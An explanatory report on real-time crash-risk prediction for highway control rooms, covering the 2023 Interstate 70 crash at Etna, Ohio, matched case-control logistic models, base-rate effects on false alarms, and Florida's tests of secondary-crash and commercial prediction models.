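# Real-time crash-risk prediction in highway management: warnings, countermeasures and evidence

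## What highway control rooms do, and what a crash prediction adds

Real-time crash-risk prediction uses current data on traffic, weather and the road to estimate how likely a crash is on one stretch of highway in the next minutes or hours. Researchers and a few highway agencies have built models that do this, hoping that road operators can then act before a crash, for instance by lowering a speed limit or moving a patrol car. These operators work in a traffic management centre, the control room from which an agency watches its roads and operates signs, signals and patrols. What a prediction could add depends on what they already know and can do. A 2023 crash in Ohio, which federal investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute, illustrates both.

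At about 8:47 a.m. on 14 November 2023, a truck travelling west at about 72 mph on Interstate 70 near Etna, Ohio, ran into the back of a line of traffic moving at 3 to 15 mph. The truck pushed a car into a coach carrying 52 school students, and a fire started. Three people in the car and three on the coach died. The weather was clear and the road dry.

In *Multivehicle Collision and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 70* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, traced the trouble to a crash an hour earlier. At 7:51, four vehicles collided in the left lane, 1.6 miles further west. The crash damaged only property and blocked the lane for about 23 minutes. By the time a state trooper arrived at 8:14, the vehicles were in the median, inches from moving traffic. The trooper did not call the Ohio Department of Transportation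 (ODOT), which runs the control room, because all lanes were open. The queue remained, and a state traffic camera at the next interchange filmed it. ODOT got its first call at 8:55, eight minutes after the fatal crash.

The trooper had followed the rules. Ohio's training was based on a federal manual that sorts incidents by how long they close a lane. A closure of under 30 minutes counts as minor, and the responders on the scene handle the traffic. The training advised contacting ODOT about longer closures and required it only for major incidents, meaning closures of more than two hours. A short closure on a busy road can still leave a long queue.

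NTSB put the probable cause down to the truck driver's inattention, for reasons it could not establish. Other drivers had seen the brake lights and slowed without emergency braking. It also named two contributing factors: the lack of an adequate way to monitor the queue and warn approaching drivers, and the lack of a system in the cab to bring the driver's attention back to the road. Its eight new recommendations went to several bodies:

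- The Federal Highway Administration should tell states to classify incidents by their effect on traffic as well as by closure time, and to make sure responders contact the transport agency whenever a queue has formed or probably will. It should write this into the federal manual, and add end-of-queue warnings to its published list of proven safety measures.
- ODOT should adopt a statewide strategy for variable speed limits at places with heavy congestion, many crashes or a high likelihood of queues after an incident.
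- The federal vehicle-safety regulator should require driver monitoring systems in commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds.
- Trucking and bus associations and unions should promote in-cab queue alerts and collision-avoidance equipment to their members (two recommendations).
- The school district should favour coach operators that provide and require lap/shoulder belts.

None of the eight requires predicting a crash. By 8:14 the danger at Etna was a slow queue on a fast road, which a speed measurement or a phone call would have revealed. A prediction could have helped in two ways, both harder than detecting a queue. It could have warned of a crash before 7:51, when there was none to report, or it could have identified this queue, among all those in Ohio that morning, as one that somebody was likely to hit.

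Crashes like the one at Etna are secondary crashes, meaning they happen in the queue or disturbance caused by an earlier crash. Ohio had 382 in 2023 and 499 in 2025, according to Boratyn (2026) in *ODOT Director Encourages Collaboration to Improve Highway Incident Safety*. AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT Unveils Traffic Congestion Detection System* gives a much larger figure of 8,811 "end-of-queue" crashes in 2023, which presumably includes crashes in everyday congestion as well as in queues left by crashes. Both counts are uncertain because police have to recognise the link to an earlier crash and record it. As of 2023, only 18 states had a field for secondary crashes on their report forms.

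### How a control room learns of trouble

Highway control rooms mostly learn of a crash when someone reports it. *CV Safety Alert and Predictive Crash Location Integration* (Hegemier, Sekela and colleagues, 2026), a report on an Ohio Department of Transportation (ODOT) project, lists Ohio's sources as emergency calls, roadside cameras, the state's own patrol trucks, emails from police, and reports from users of the navigation app Waze. Each source has gaps. Callers often cannot see a mile marker and guess their location, so dispatchers may send several crews to different places. Not every Waze report reaches ODOT. Less busy roads have few cameras and patrols, and if a partner agency forgets to call, operators may not learn of a crash until traffic has backed up badly.

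Control rooms also measure traffic directly. Operators on Interstate 670 in Ohio watch volumes and speeds at fixed stations along the road. ODOT also buys speed data that a contractor derives from the movements of vehicles such as delivery vans and private cars. After the Etna crash, ODOT added cameras on I-70 with software that detects slow or stopped traffic and alerts the control room.

### What it can do about it

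For Ohio, NTSB singled out variable speed limits, which change with conditions and appear on electronic signs. They are mandatory only where police can enforce them, and otherwise advisory. In 2024 Ohio had them on three corridors. On Interstate 90, near Lake Erie, the control room lowers limits for weather and incidents. On parts of Interstates 670 and 275, it uses them when it opens the left shoulder as an extra lane in heavy traffic. I-70 at Etna had none. NTSB conceded that an inattentive driver might have missed the signs, but argued that they could still have slowed the truck by slowing the traffic around it, since the truck was generally keeping pace with that traffic.

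Dynamic message signs, which show changing text at the roadside, can warn of a queue or suggest another route. Lane control signs hang over the road and open, close or restrict a single lane. Ramp meters are traffic lights on entry ramps that let vehicles join the highway a few at a time. Ohio also sends patrol trucks to help stranded drivers, and Indiana sends trucks with message boards and flashing lights to the back of a queue.

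Some of this runs without an operator. A queue warning, for example, is a message that traffic ahead is slow or stopped, triggered by measured speeds. In early 2024, Ohio switched on the first of 13 planned sites, on I-70 near the crash. Columbus public broadcaster WOSU (2024) reports that cameras there scan a section of road for congestion and light up a sign two miles away, and that each site costs $300,000 to $600,000. The sign is about 0.9 miles upstream of where the truck hit the queue.

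### Four tasks that go by similar names

Agencies use the word "predictive" for four tasks that have little in common, so it helps to check which one an agency means in a press release.

Long-run ranking identifies the places on a network where crashes are most likely over a period of years. IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, described an example from Montgomery County, Maryland, in July 2026. County planners and researchers at the University of North Carolina assembled 170 variables on road segments and 282 on intersections, then modelled where severe and fatal crashes occur and why. They picked out the 200 sites with the highest risk for key crash types, including sites where no crash had yet happened. This avoids "chasing crashes", which means repairing the last crash site and leaving similar ones alone. Remedies matched to these risks include raised crossings, better lighting,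 protected left turns and speed humps. The tool is predictive, as IIHS says, but its risk estimates don't change with the time of day, so they can't help an operator decide what to do in the next ten minutes.

Real-time crash risk is the estimated chance of a crash on one stretch of road in the next few minutes or hours. It changes with traffic and weather, so a road with a good long-term safety record can have a high risk during an ice storm.

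Congestion prediction forecasts slow traffic. Ohio plans such a model to help engineers decide when to open shoulder lanes. Congestion and crashes are related, as Etna showed, but an icy road at night may be dangerous even when it is nearly empty, and dense traffic moving at a steady crawl may cause delay but few serious injuries.

Detecting a crash that has already happened requires no forecast. The ODOT project combined its prototype risk score, on one dashboard, with a system that passes airbag alerts from car makers to emergency dispatchers. These alerts could shorten the wait for an ambulance, especially on rural roads. When the team reported, however, the live data came from only one manufacturer, were updated once a day, and included about two automatic crash calls a day across the whole state. Hegemier and colleagues open with the Etna crash and present both the risk score and the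 airbag alerts as ways to apply NTSB's recommendations, but the 7:51 collision was minor and may well not have set off an airbag.

### From data to driver

To act on a crash prediction, an agency needs data, a model that turns the data into a risk score, a threshold that triggers an action, drivers who respond to that action, and an evaluation of whether crashes fell. The in-cab alerts that Ohio was already paying for in 2023 involved most of these steps, but used the difference between two measured speeds instead of a risk score. Software was meant to send trucks a chime and a visual warning whenever traffic on a nearby section ran at least 35 mph slower than on theirs. The Etna queue met that criterion, but a technical fault, since corrected, stopped the alert from going out. The alert would not have reached the truck anyway, because the truck's electronic logging device could not run the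 app. Drivers also have to respond to the alerts they receive. NTSB cites an evaluation by Desai and colleagues (2024) in which about 20% of trucks slowed by 5 mph after an alert.

A crash-prediction model makes a separate prediction for each segment-window, which is one stretch of road during one time interval. The base rate is the share of all segment-windows in which a crash occurs, and it is very small even on a busy road. Crashes within a mile of the Etna site had averaged 26 a year. If that stretch is one segment and the year is divided into 35,040 quarter-hours, a crash occurs in about one segment-window in 1,350.

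Now suppose a model raised 1,350 alarms there in a year, nearly four a day, and 10 of the 26 crashes fell inside them. (The model is invented; the crash count is real.)

- Recall, the share of crashes for which the model had raised an alarm, is 10 out of 26, or 38%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that a crash followed, is 10 out of 1,350, or 0.7%.
- Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 10: a crash is ten times likelier during an alarm than on average.
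- The false-positive rate is the share of crash-free segment-windows that the model flagged, 1,340 out of 35,014, or 3.8%.

Here, 99.3% of the alarms were false. This share is different from the false-positive rate, but reports use "false alarm rate" for both, so the same model can look excellent or useless depending on which one an agency or vendor quotes.

The alarm threshold is the risk score above which the system issues a warning or takes another action. Lowering it catches more crashes but produces more false alarms. The agency responds to an alarm with a countermeasure, which is any action meant to make a crash less likely or less severe. Evaluators often express a countermeasure's effect as a crash modification factor, the number by which to multiply expected crashes once it is in place. A factor of 0.87 means 13% fewer crashes.

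### What agencies do today

Few agencies act on crash predictions. Hegemier and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system was yet available to identify elevated crash risk and suggest a response. Their own risk score ran on a prototype dashboard and was not yet connected to the control room's main software.

Most automatic responses react to something a sensor has just measured, usually speed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Active Traffic Management* (2026) defines active traffic management as managing congestion based on "current and predicted traffic conditions", yet a typical example in it is a dust-warning system in Arizona. In one storm, visibility fell below 300 feet and the signs lowered the speed limit from 75 mph to 35. Texas came a little closer to forecasting on a 100-mile corridor with roadworks. According to TxDOT's *Tools and strategies to mitigate end-of-queue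 crashes*, planners used traffic volumes, location, weekday and hour to decide where to place queue-warning equipment each night, but the signs displayed warnings only after measured speeds dropped.

Operators can check measured speed, which is part of its appeal. If software reports a queue, a camera will usually show one. Operators cannot check a high crash-risk score this way, because traffic may be flowing normally and will nearly always continue to.

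## How a model turns traffic data into a crash-risk score

Researchers build most crash-risk models by fitting a formula that distinguishes between sensor readings taken in the minutes before past crashes and readings taken in ordinary traffic. In live use, the formula takes the latest readings and returns a score that rises as traffic becomes more like the pre-crash cases.

Predicting crash risk from traffic data became practical in the late 1990s, when researchers could use readings from highway agencies' traffic-monitoring systems. Park and Oh's history of this research, in *Relating Freeway Traffic Accidents to Inductive Loop Detector Data Using Logistic Regression*, begins with a 2001 study of Interstate 880 in California. Using data on only 52 crashes, Oh and colleagues found that the spread of speeds over five minutes was the best sign of a coming crash. Lee, Saccomanno and Hellinga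 followed in 2002 and 2003 with 13 months of data from a freeway in Ontario, Canada, and introduced the idea of "crash precursors", such as dense traffic and a difference in speed between neighbouring detectors.

Mohamed Abdel-Aty's group at the University of Central Florida then developed the method that most later studies adopted. The group's report to the state, *Linking Crash Patterns to ITS-Related Archived Data* (Abdel-Aty, Pande and colleagues, 2004), lists every coefficient, so a reader can follow the calculation from sensor readings to crash-risk score.

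### From detector readings to variables

Abdel-Aty and colleagues studied 36 miles of Interstate 4 through Orlando, which had 69 detector stations about half a mile apart. Each station had loops, which are wire coils under the road surface, in every through lane. Every 30 seconds the loops measured average speed, volume (the number of vehicles) and occupancy (the percentage of time that a vehicle is over the loop, used as a proxy for density). The researchers first removed impossible values, such as speeds above 100 mph or a speed above zero when the vehicle count was zero.

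Loops also break down. Of the 3,755 crashes on the road from 1999 to 2002, 1,705 had no data from any of the seven stations the team wanted to use, and a live system would have the same gaps.

A single 30-second reading is noisy, so the team pooled ten readings from each of three lanes into one five-minute average and one standard deviation. They also tried three-minute periods, but the five-minute figures were more strongly linked to crashes.

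Their most useful variable was the coefficient of variation of speed, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If traffic averages 50 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph, the coefficient is 10%. At an average of 20 mph with a standard deviation of 10 mph, it is 50%. The team used the coefficient's base-10 logarithm because a few very high values would otherwise dominate.

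They then looked for where and when the signal was strongest. They used data from the station nearest each crash, four stations upstream and two downstream, and divided the half hour before the crash into five-minute periods. At the nearest station, a tenfold rise in the coefficient of variation in the last five minutes was associated with about six times the crash risk. Five to ten minutes before the crash, the ratio was 4.8, and at the station furthest upstream it was about 1.8.

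Traffic data from the last five minutes before a crash can give the strongest signal, but most researchers leave them out because nobody could act on the warning in time. *Application of Dynamic Crash Prediction Methodologies to FDOT Safety and Transportation System* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 studies and found that 23 of them identified five to ten minutes before the crash as the most informative period. That leaves an operator a few minutes at best, since software needs time to compute the score and drivers need time to reach a sign. The commercial model that Wang and colleagues tested in Florida instead predicts crash risk for three-hour windows, using the previous nine hours of data.

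Three variables survived in the final I-4 model, all from five to ten minutes before the crash:

- the coefficient of variation of speed at the nearest station (higher means more risk);
- average occupancy at the next station downstream (higher means more risk);
- the standard deviation of volume at that downstream station (lower means more risk).

Together they describe stop-and-go traffic running into a dense, steady flow. Abdel-Aty and colleagues suggest that drivers relax when the gaps between vehicles stay constant, but this is a guess, as the detectors record nothing about drivers. Evidence from Tokyo also suggests that downstream conditions matter. *Revisiting Classical Two-phase and Kerner Three-phase Traffic Flow Theories* (Hossain, Huda and colleagues, 2025) studied 620 crashes on expressways with detectors about every 250 metres. Standard speed-density curves fitted pre-crash readings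 better at the nearest downstream detector than at the upstream one. They also fitted pre-crash traffic less well than normal traffic.

The I-4 model has no weather variable, because the team knew whether it was raining at each crash but not at the non-crash times they used for comparison. Abdel-Aty, Pande and colleagues, in *Relating crash occurrence to freeway loop detectors data, weather conditions*, later built a "rain index" from archived rain records around the road, which improved the classification. The 2004 model accounted for the shape of the road only indirectly, through the choice of comparison cases.

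### Choosing the ordinary traffic

Crashes are so rare that a model trained on every time window for every road segment could be right almost every time by never predicting one. Researchers therefore train on the crashes and only a small sample of the crash-free windows. Of the 36 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 used matched case-control sampling, a design from epidemiology that compares each patient with healthy people who are similar in other respects.

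In the I-4 study, a crash near station 30 at 6 p.m. on Monday 12 April 1999 would be matched with readings from the same stations at 6 p.m. on other Mondays that season. The team picked five such controls at random for each crash. All six cases share the same curves, ramps and commuters, so these cannot explain why one ended in a crash. The model therefore estimates only whether traffic is more dangerous than usual for that place and time, and cannot rank roads or hours by danger.

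Other researchers have defined "ordinary" differently. In a study of a Korean freeway, Park and Oh used the same place and time on the previous day, so a Monday crash was compared with a Sunday. Hossain and colleagues chose random moments with no crash in the three hours before or after. Random moments include quiet nights, so a model trained on them may partly learn to recognise rush hour.

Traffic data also explains some kinds of crash better than others. When Park and Oh put all 939 crashes into one model, its R-square, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.02. For collisions between vehicles, including rear-end crashes, it was 0.30. Abdel-Aty and colleagues kept only multi-vehicle crashes in their final model, reasoning that single-vehicle crashes mostly come from a driver's own error.

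### The formula and a worked example

Logistic regression expresses risk as odds, meaning the chance of a crash divided by the chance of no crash. For a matched design the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

where p is the probability of a crash, the x's are the traffic variables, and the β's are the weights to be estimated. The term αⱼ is the baseline for matched set j, and it absorbs everything the six cases have in common.

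To estimate the weights, the conditional version of the method takes each set of six and asks: given that exactly one of these cases was a crash, how probable is it that it was the one that really was? Writing βx for the weighted sum of the variables, the answer is

exp(βx of the crash) / sum of exp(βx) over all six cases

The baseline αⱼ multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same amount, so it cancels. The software then searches for the weights that maximize the probability of the observed crashes across all 1,528 sets.

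Because αⱼ has dropped out, the model gives no probability. It does give an odds ratio, which compares the present traffic with average crash-free traffic. With the weights from I-4, rounded, this is

odds ratio = exp[1.214 × (V − 0.952) + 0.0247 × (O − 13.26) − 0.191 × (S − 2.564)]

V is the logarithm of the coefficient of variation of speed, O is downstream occupancy, and S is the standard deviation of downstream volume. The numbers subtracted are the averages for ordinary traffic.

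On 6 April 1999, a crash happened near station 34 at 4:35 p.m. Ten minutes earlier, V was 1.69, O was 19.97 and S was 2.44. Their three terms were 0.896, 0.166 and 0.024, which add up to 1.086. Since exp(1.086) is about 2.96, the odds of a crash were about three times their usual level. Most of the increase came from speed variation. The standard deviation of speed was 49% of the average, compared with about 9% in ordinary traffic.

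The team flagged every case with an odds ratio above 1, which caught 62% of crashes but also flagged 47% of ordinary cases. Both figures come from the data the team had used to fit the model. Abdel-Aty, Uddin and colleagues (2004) reported in *Predicting Freeway Crashes From Loop Detector Data By Matched Case-Control Logistic Regression* that an earlier version identified more than 69% of crashes. A figure like this means little without the share of ordinary traffic that the model also flagged. When Park and Oh raised their alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the false-positive rate for collisions fell from 22% to 2%, but recall also fell, from 69% to 32%.

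### From a score to a probability

Some models do return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. If researchers trained the model on one crash for every four crash-free windows, though, the number is the probability of a crash in a world where a fifth of all windows contain one. The correction rescales the odds:

real odds = model odds × (crash odds on the road / crash odds in the sample)

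At the Etna base rate of about 1 in 1,350, a score of 0.8 from a model trained on one crash for every four non-crash cases means a crash risk of about 1.2%, or about 16 times the average there. The score gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The crash odds are 1 to 4 in the sample but about 1 to 1,349 on the road, so the real odds are 4 × 4 / 1,349, or about 0.012.

The correction assumes that the crash-free windows are a random sample of all crash-free windows, and that the model's scores are accurate probabilities within the sample. Matched samples don't meet the first condition, so an agency using one needs a separate estimate of the normal risk at that place and hour, which it can multiply by the odds ratio. If the normal risk were the Etna rate, the I-4 odds ratio of 2.96 would give a crash risk of about 1 in 460.

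Rescaling does not change which windows score highest, so recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Precision does change, and a precision figure from a balanced sample is almost no use for estimating precision on a real road.

### When the recorded crash time is late

The method also depends on knowing when each crash happened. Suppose a crash occurs at 4:25 and the police record it as 4:35. The readings from "five to ten minutes before the crash" then come from 4:25 to 4:30, when a queue is already forming behind the wreck. A model trained on such records learns that a sudden queue means a crash is coming. It does very well on archived data with the same error, but on the road it would in effect detect crashes that had already happened instead of predicting them.

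To address this problem, Abdel-Aty and colleagues tried to estimate the true crash times from traffic data. After a crash, the tail of the queue moves upstream as a shock wave, and speeds drop at one detector after another. In an invented example, the drop reaches a station 0.3 miles upstream of the crash at 4:41 and the next station, half a mile further on, at 4:44. The wave is moving at 10 mph, so it took about two minutes to cover the first 0.3 miles, and the crash happened at about 4:39. The method worked when the team tested it on simulated crashes.

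The researchers could apply their method for correcting crash times to only 556 real crashes, because detectors were often missing and crashes on the shoulder or median left no clear trace in the traffic data. For the rest they kept the reported time, arguing that Florida logged reports automatically and that drivers with mobile phones call quickly. Only about a quarter of the crashes with any detector data had a corrected time, yet the researchers state that their findings rest on accurately estimated crash times and so avoid errors in the reported times.

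Leaving out the last five minutes protects only against recording errors of up to five minutes. A true precursor would produce the strong signal at the nearest station just before the recorded crash time, but so would crash times recorded late. Later studies that take crash times straight from police records have the same weakness.

### From one formula to many

Logistic regression adds up weighted variables, so it misses the effects of combinations of variables unless a researcher includes them. Machine-learning methods can learn these effects from the data. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each built on a different part of the data. A neural network passes the variables through layers of adjustable weights. An ensemble combines several such models.

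Despite the variety of methods, the gains are modest. In the review by Wang and colleagues, reported success rates ranged from 58% to 82% for logistic and similar models, and from 70% to 86% for neural networks. They warn that these figures come from selected test data and may not hold in practice.

Better data may help more than better algorithms. Loop detectors measure traffic only at fixed points, whereas connected vehicles and navigation apps can report speeds along the whole road and events such as hard braking. Su (2026), in *Relationship analysis between traffic status, risky driving behaviors, and crash probability*, used in-vehicle navigation data from the 30 minutes before crashes. Changes in traffic and in risky driving on the downstream segment were associated with higher crash probabilities, which is consistent with the earlier findings from Orlando and Tokyo. Su works for AutoNavi,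 a navigation company.

### Florida's secondary-crash model

The most detailed recent example, from the same Florida group, is *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026). Its model runs once a crash has happened and estimates whether, and where, another will follow in the traffic behind it. Earlier models of this kind relied on the first crash's severity and duration, which agencies often confirm only days later. This one uses only the traffic, weather and road-layout data that a control room has at the time.

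Their data cover 21,236 crashes from 2019 to 2022 on Interstates 4, 75 and 95 in central Florida, which they divided into 1,278 segments. They classed 513 of these crashes as secondary, meaning that each came within two hours of an earlier crash and no more than two miles upstream of it, on a segment where traffic was slower than normal for that time. To follow the disturbance along the road, they took traffic data from 5 to 25 minutes before each secondary crash, using locations progressively closer to the first crash as they went further back in time.

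They then trained three models:

- The primary-crash model estimates whether a crash will lead to another, by comparing crashes that did with crashes that did not.
- Secondary model 1 compares traffic before secondary crashes with traffic after ordinary crashes at the same place and hour.
- Secondary model 2 compares traffic before secondary crashes with crash-free traffic at the same place, weekday and time.

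Each model runs six algorithms and keeps the highest estimate. The system raises an alarm if any of the three models does.

Han and colleagues trained the models on a random 70% of the cases and tested them on the other 30%. The table shows the results at a false-positive rate of 0.20. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random crash case above a random comparison case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

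| Model | Test cases (positive / comparison) | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-crash model | 156 / 5,099 | 36% | 0.65 |
| Secondary model 1 | 135 / 357 | 56% | 0.74 |
| Secondary model 2 | 154 / 538 | 84% | 0.90 |
| All three combined | not listed | 91% | 0.95 |

The 91% may overstate how well the system would perform in live use. It depends heavily on secondary model 2, which has the easiest task, telling the aftermath of a crash from a normal day. That task is easier still because a crash was labelled secondary only if traffic was already slow. In live use the system runs only after a crash, when the traffic behind is often disturbed whether or not a second crash follows. Secondary model 1 was tested on a task closer to this, and it caught 56%.

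The test was also easier than real use would be. Han and colleagues aimed for four comparison cases per secondary crash, and the two secondary models ended up with fewer, whereas crashes are much rarer on a real road. Because the data were split at random, the test crashes come from the same roads and years as the training crashes, and two secondary crashes that followed the same initial crash can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. A fairer test would have trained the models on the first three years and predicted the fourth. The paper lists no test set for the combined model, and Han and colleagues say they had no data from other freeways to try it on.

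The any-of-three rule also has a drawback, because at fixed thresholds it can only add alarms. It therefore reduces missed crashes, although Han and colleagues write that it helps reduce false positives. Taking the highest of six estimates similarly raises scores, so the result is better read as a ranking than as a probability.

In secondary model 1, the most important variable was the coefficient of variation of speed five to ten minutes before the crash, which was also the most important variable in the 2004 I-4 model.

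### What happened in the control room

The group had been trying to get such models into control rooms for some time. *Real-Time Crash Risk Visualization Tool for Traffic Safety Management*, a 2019 presentation by Abdel-Aty, showed a crash-risk display for operators and listed "adoption" among the remaining challenges.

The secondary-crash model runs in the regional traffic management centre for central Florida. When a crash occurs, the software scores the segment where it happened and the five segments upstream every minute for two hours. Each update takes about 38 seconds. If a score passes the threshold, the traffic managers get a warning and decide what to do.

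Between 1 November and 18 December 2023, with the threshold at 0.9, the system caught 19 of 24 secondary crashes, a recall of 79%. With so few crashes, the true recall could be from 60% to 90%. The false alarm rate was 0.34, up from 0.20 in the test, but Han and colleagues do not explain what it is a share of. If it is the share of ordinary crashes that triggered a warning, and crashes continued at their 2019–22 pace, managers received about 230 false warnings alongside the 19 correct ones. The paper also does not report the time between a warning and the crash, which determines whether anyone could have acted on the warning.

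Han and colleagues report no effect on crashes and do not describe what managers did with the warnings. The work was part of a state programme with an $11.9 million federal grant. The Florida Department of Transportation's page on the programme, *ATTAIN Central Florida*, covers pedestrian warnings, bus priority, driverless shuttles and a model that forecasts traffic 30 minutes ahead to choose diversion routes, but does not mention crash prediction.

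## How often the warnings are right

Even a good model raises far more false alarms than true ones. The ratio depends on the base rate of crashes, which anyone can calculate from an agency's crash count.

Take 8.5 miles of Interstate 95 in Broward County, Florida, where Wang and colleagues tested a commercial model for the state. About 300,000 vehicles a day use this road, and it includes five of the seven worst stretches of I-95 in the county for crashes. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 2,617 crashes a year, or about seven a day. (Their own yearly chart averages 2,921, but the higher number would barely change the sums.)

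Dividing the road into 0.4-mile segments, about the distance between its detectors, and treating the two directions separately gives about 43 segments. A year has 105,120 five-minute windows, so the road has about 4.5 million segment-windows a year. At most 2,617 of them contain a crash, so the base rate is at most about 6 in 10,000.

Now suppose a model has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, which is roughly what researchers report. In 10,000 segment-windows:

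- 6 contain a crash, and the model flags about 4.2 of them;
- 9,994 contain no crash, and the model flags 1,999 of them.

With 2,003 alarms for 4.2 crashes, about one alarm in 480 precedes a crash. The control room would get nearly 2,500 alarms a day from this one road, and about five would be correct.

A crash is still about 3.5 times likelier during one of these alarms than on average. There is a shortcut for working out this lift:

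lift = precision / base rate = (crashes caught / alarms) ÷ (crashes / windows) = recall / share of windows flagged

The model catches 70% of crashes by flagging 20% of windows, so a flagged window is 70 / 20 = 3.5 times as likely as the average window to precede a crash. This calculation is useful because some agencies publish these two percentages but not the precision or base rate.

For one alarm in ten to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.4%. Raising the threshold lowers the rate, but not that far. At Park and Oh's stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of 2%, about one alarm in 105 on I-95 would be right, and the model would miss two-thirds of the crashes.

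### Why published figures look better

Researchers seldom publish a number like one in 480, because most of them use the crash-heavy samples described earlier. Wang and colleagues found that studies with a fixed ratio used between one and ten crash-free cases for each crash, while I-95 has nearly 1,700. The table shows the same model, with the same recall and false-positive rate, at different ratios.

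| Crash-free cases per crash | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,666 (I-95, five-minute windows) | 0.2% |

A researcher who reports 78% has made no arithmetical mistake, but the figure describes a road on which every second window contains a crash.

"False alarm rate" has two meanings, which adds to the confusion. In their review of earlier studies, Wang and colleagues define the "successful alarm rate" and the "false alarm rate" as the shares of alarms that were right and wrong. By those definitions, each study's two figures should add up to 100%, but they are 55% and 10% for a Tokyo study of expressway ramps and 68% and 21% for a study in Santiago, Chile. The figures are almost certainly recall and false-positive rate instead. With the Tokyo figures, about one alarm in 300 would be right on I-95, so anyone who took the 55% to be precision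 would overestimate it by a factor of more than 150.

### Florida's test of a commercial model

Developers usually test their own models on saved data. The Florida study, which the state published in November 2020, is a rare case of outsiders testing a product. Wang and colleagues looked at 11 possible vendors and found three that said they could predict crashes. Only WayCare, a start-up based in Tel Aviv, had a working system and agreed to finish within the budget and schedule. WayCare reported that its model predicted 56% of crashes in a Las Vegas pilot, but gave no false alarm rate with that figure.

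WayCare trained its model on traffic and crash records from 2015 to 2019. Wang and colleagues then tested it on data from January, February and July 2020, using four windows a day: 6 to 9 a.m., noon to 3 p.m., 3 to 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. to midnight. For each window, they uploaded nine hours of detector readings and crash reports, and the software marked the zones where it expected a crash in the next three hours. They attempted 2,912 forecasts, which implies that they divided I-95 into eight zones, presumably four in each direction and each about two miles long.

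These units are far larger than the five-minute windows in the arithmetic above, so they contain crashes much more often. On I-95, 9% of the tested windows contained a crash. High precision is therefore easier to achieve, but an alarm is much less informative. An operator might learn only that there may be a crash somewhere on a two-mile stretch before six o'clock.

The software returned a result for only 1,229 of the 2,912 forecasts (42%), and the rest stayed "in progress". Wang and colleagues suspected a software fault and judged the sample large enough. But based on their counts, about 22% of the forecasts for January and February had results, compared with 82% of those for July, so the sample is skewed, with two-thirds of the results coming from a single month of the pandemic.

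| Window | Forecasts returned | Windows with a crash | Alarms | Crash windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 a.m. | 290 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Noon–3 p.m. | 298 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 3–6 p.m. | 361 | 47 | 160 | 28 |
| 9 p.m.–midnight | 280 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,229 | 112 | 162 | 28 |

The model caught 28 crash windows and missed 84, a recall of 25%. It also raised 134 false alarms, so its precision was 17%.

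It also scored 82% on accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 91%, because it would have been right in all 1,117 windows without a crash. Wang and colleagues saw this problem and told readers to look at recall and precision instead. Agencies have reason to be wary of any vendor that leads with accuracy.

The model issued nearly all its warnings between 3 and 6 p.m. In those hours it caught 60% of the crash windows, and Wang and colleagues recommended using it on freeways first, largely because of that result. But it also flagged 44% of all the afternoon windows, so by the shortcut above its lift was about 1.3. Flagging the same number of windows at random would have caught about 21 of the 47 crash windows, and the model caught 28. Chance alone would produce a result that good only about one time in fifty, so the model probably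 had some skill, though not much.

Its lift over the whole day was higher, at 1.9, but a good part of that came from the time of day. Afternoons had about 1.4 times as many crash windows as the average tested period, which an operator could know without a prediction. Choosing among the afternoon windows added the other factor of 1.3.

WayCare had itself evaluated the model on random samples of the 2015–2019 data, covering all times of day, and reported that it caught 54% of crashes. Wang and colleagues describe their afternoon results, 55% to 64% depending on the month, as close to this. Their all-day figure of 25%, less than half of WayCare's, is the fairer comparison.

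They also ran the model on November 2017, a month that WayCare had used in training, to see whether it had memorised old data. Precision was 29% in 2017 and 17% in 2020 because crashes were less common in the 2020 windows, at 9% against 15%. The lift was 1.9 in both tests, so the model had not got worse.

WayCare's platform does not let users change the alarm threshold, so the team could not test whether a stricter setting would have given fewer and better alarms.

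#### The city street

The second site was three miles of East Sunrise Boulevard in Fort Lauderdale, with 16 sets of traffic lights. This time the software returned all 1,456 forecasts. It caught 9 of 81 crash windows (11% recall) and raised 120 false alarms (7% precision). The same number of random alarms would have caught about seven, so the test gives no good reason to think the model had any skill there.

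Wang and colleagues nevertheless called its performance "positive" from noon to 3 p.m. and from 3 to 6 p.m., and suggested that agencies with a strong need for safer main roads could consider using it. The early-afternoon results weakly support this, since the model caught 6 of 30 crash windows by flagging 13% of all windows. From 3 to 6 p.m. it caught 3 of 27 by flagging 22%, so a crash was about half as likely in a flagged window as in an average one, although with only three hits this is probably noise. Wang and colleagues attributed the poorer results to the smaller number of crashes and to traffic lights and side streets, which make traffic harder to model.

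#### Were the false alarms really false?

Wang and colleagues suggest that so many alarms had no recorded crash after them because drivers may not have reported some minor crashes to the police, and some alarms may have coincided with near-crashes, but they had no data on either. WayCare told them that in-vehicle data typically show its model predicting 20% to 30% more crashes, which official records leave out.

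If that is true and applies to I-95, the number of correct alarms would rise from 28 to about 36 out of 162, and 78% would still be false.

A bigger problem with both explanations is that unreported crashes and near-crashes also happen in windows where the model raised no alarm. Counting them only in the flagged windows would make any model look better, even one that raised alarms at random. A fair test would count them in every window, which would raise both precision and the base rate, so the lift might not change at all.

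### Missouri's crash risk areas

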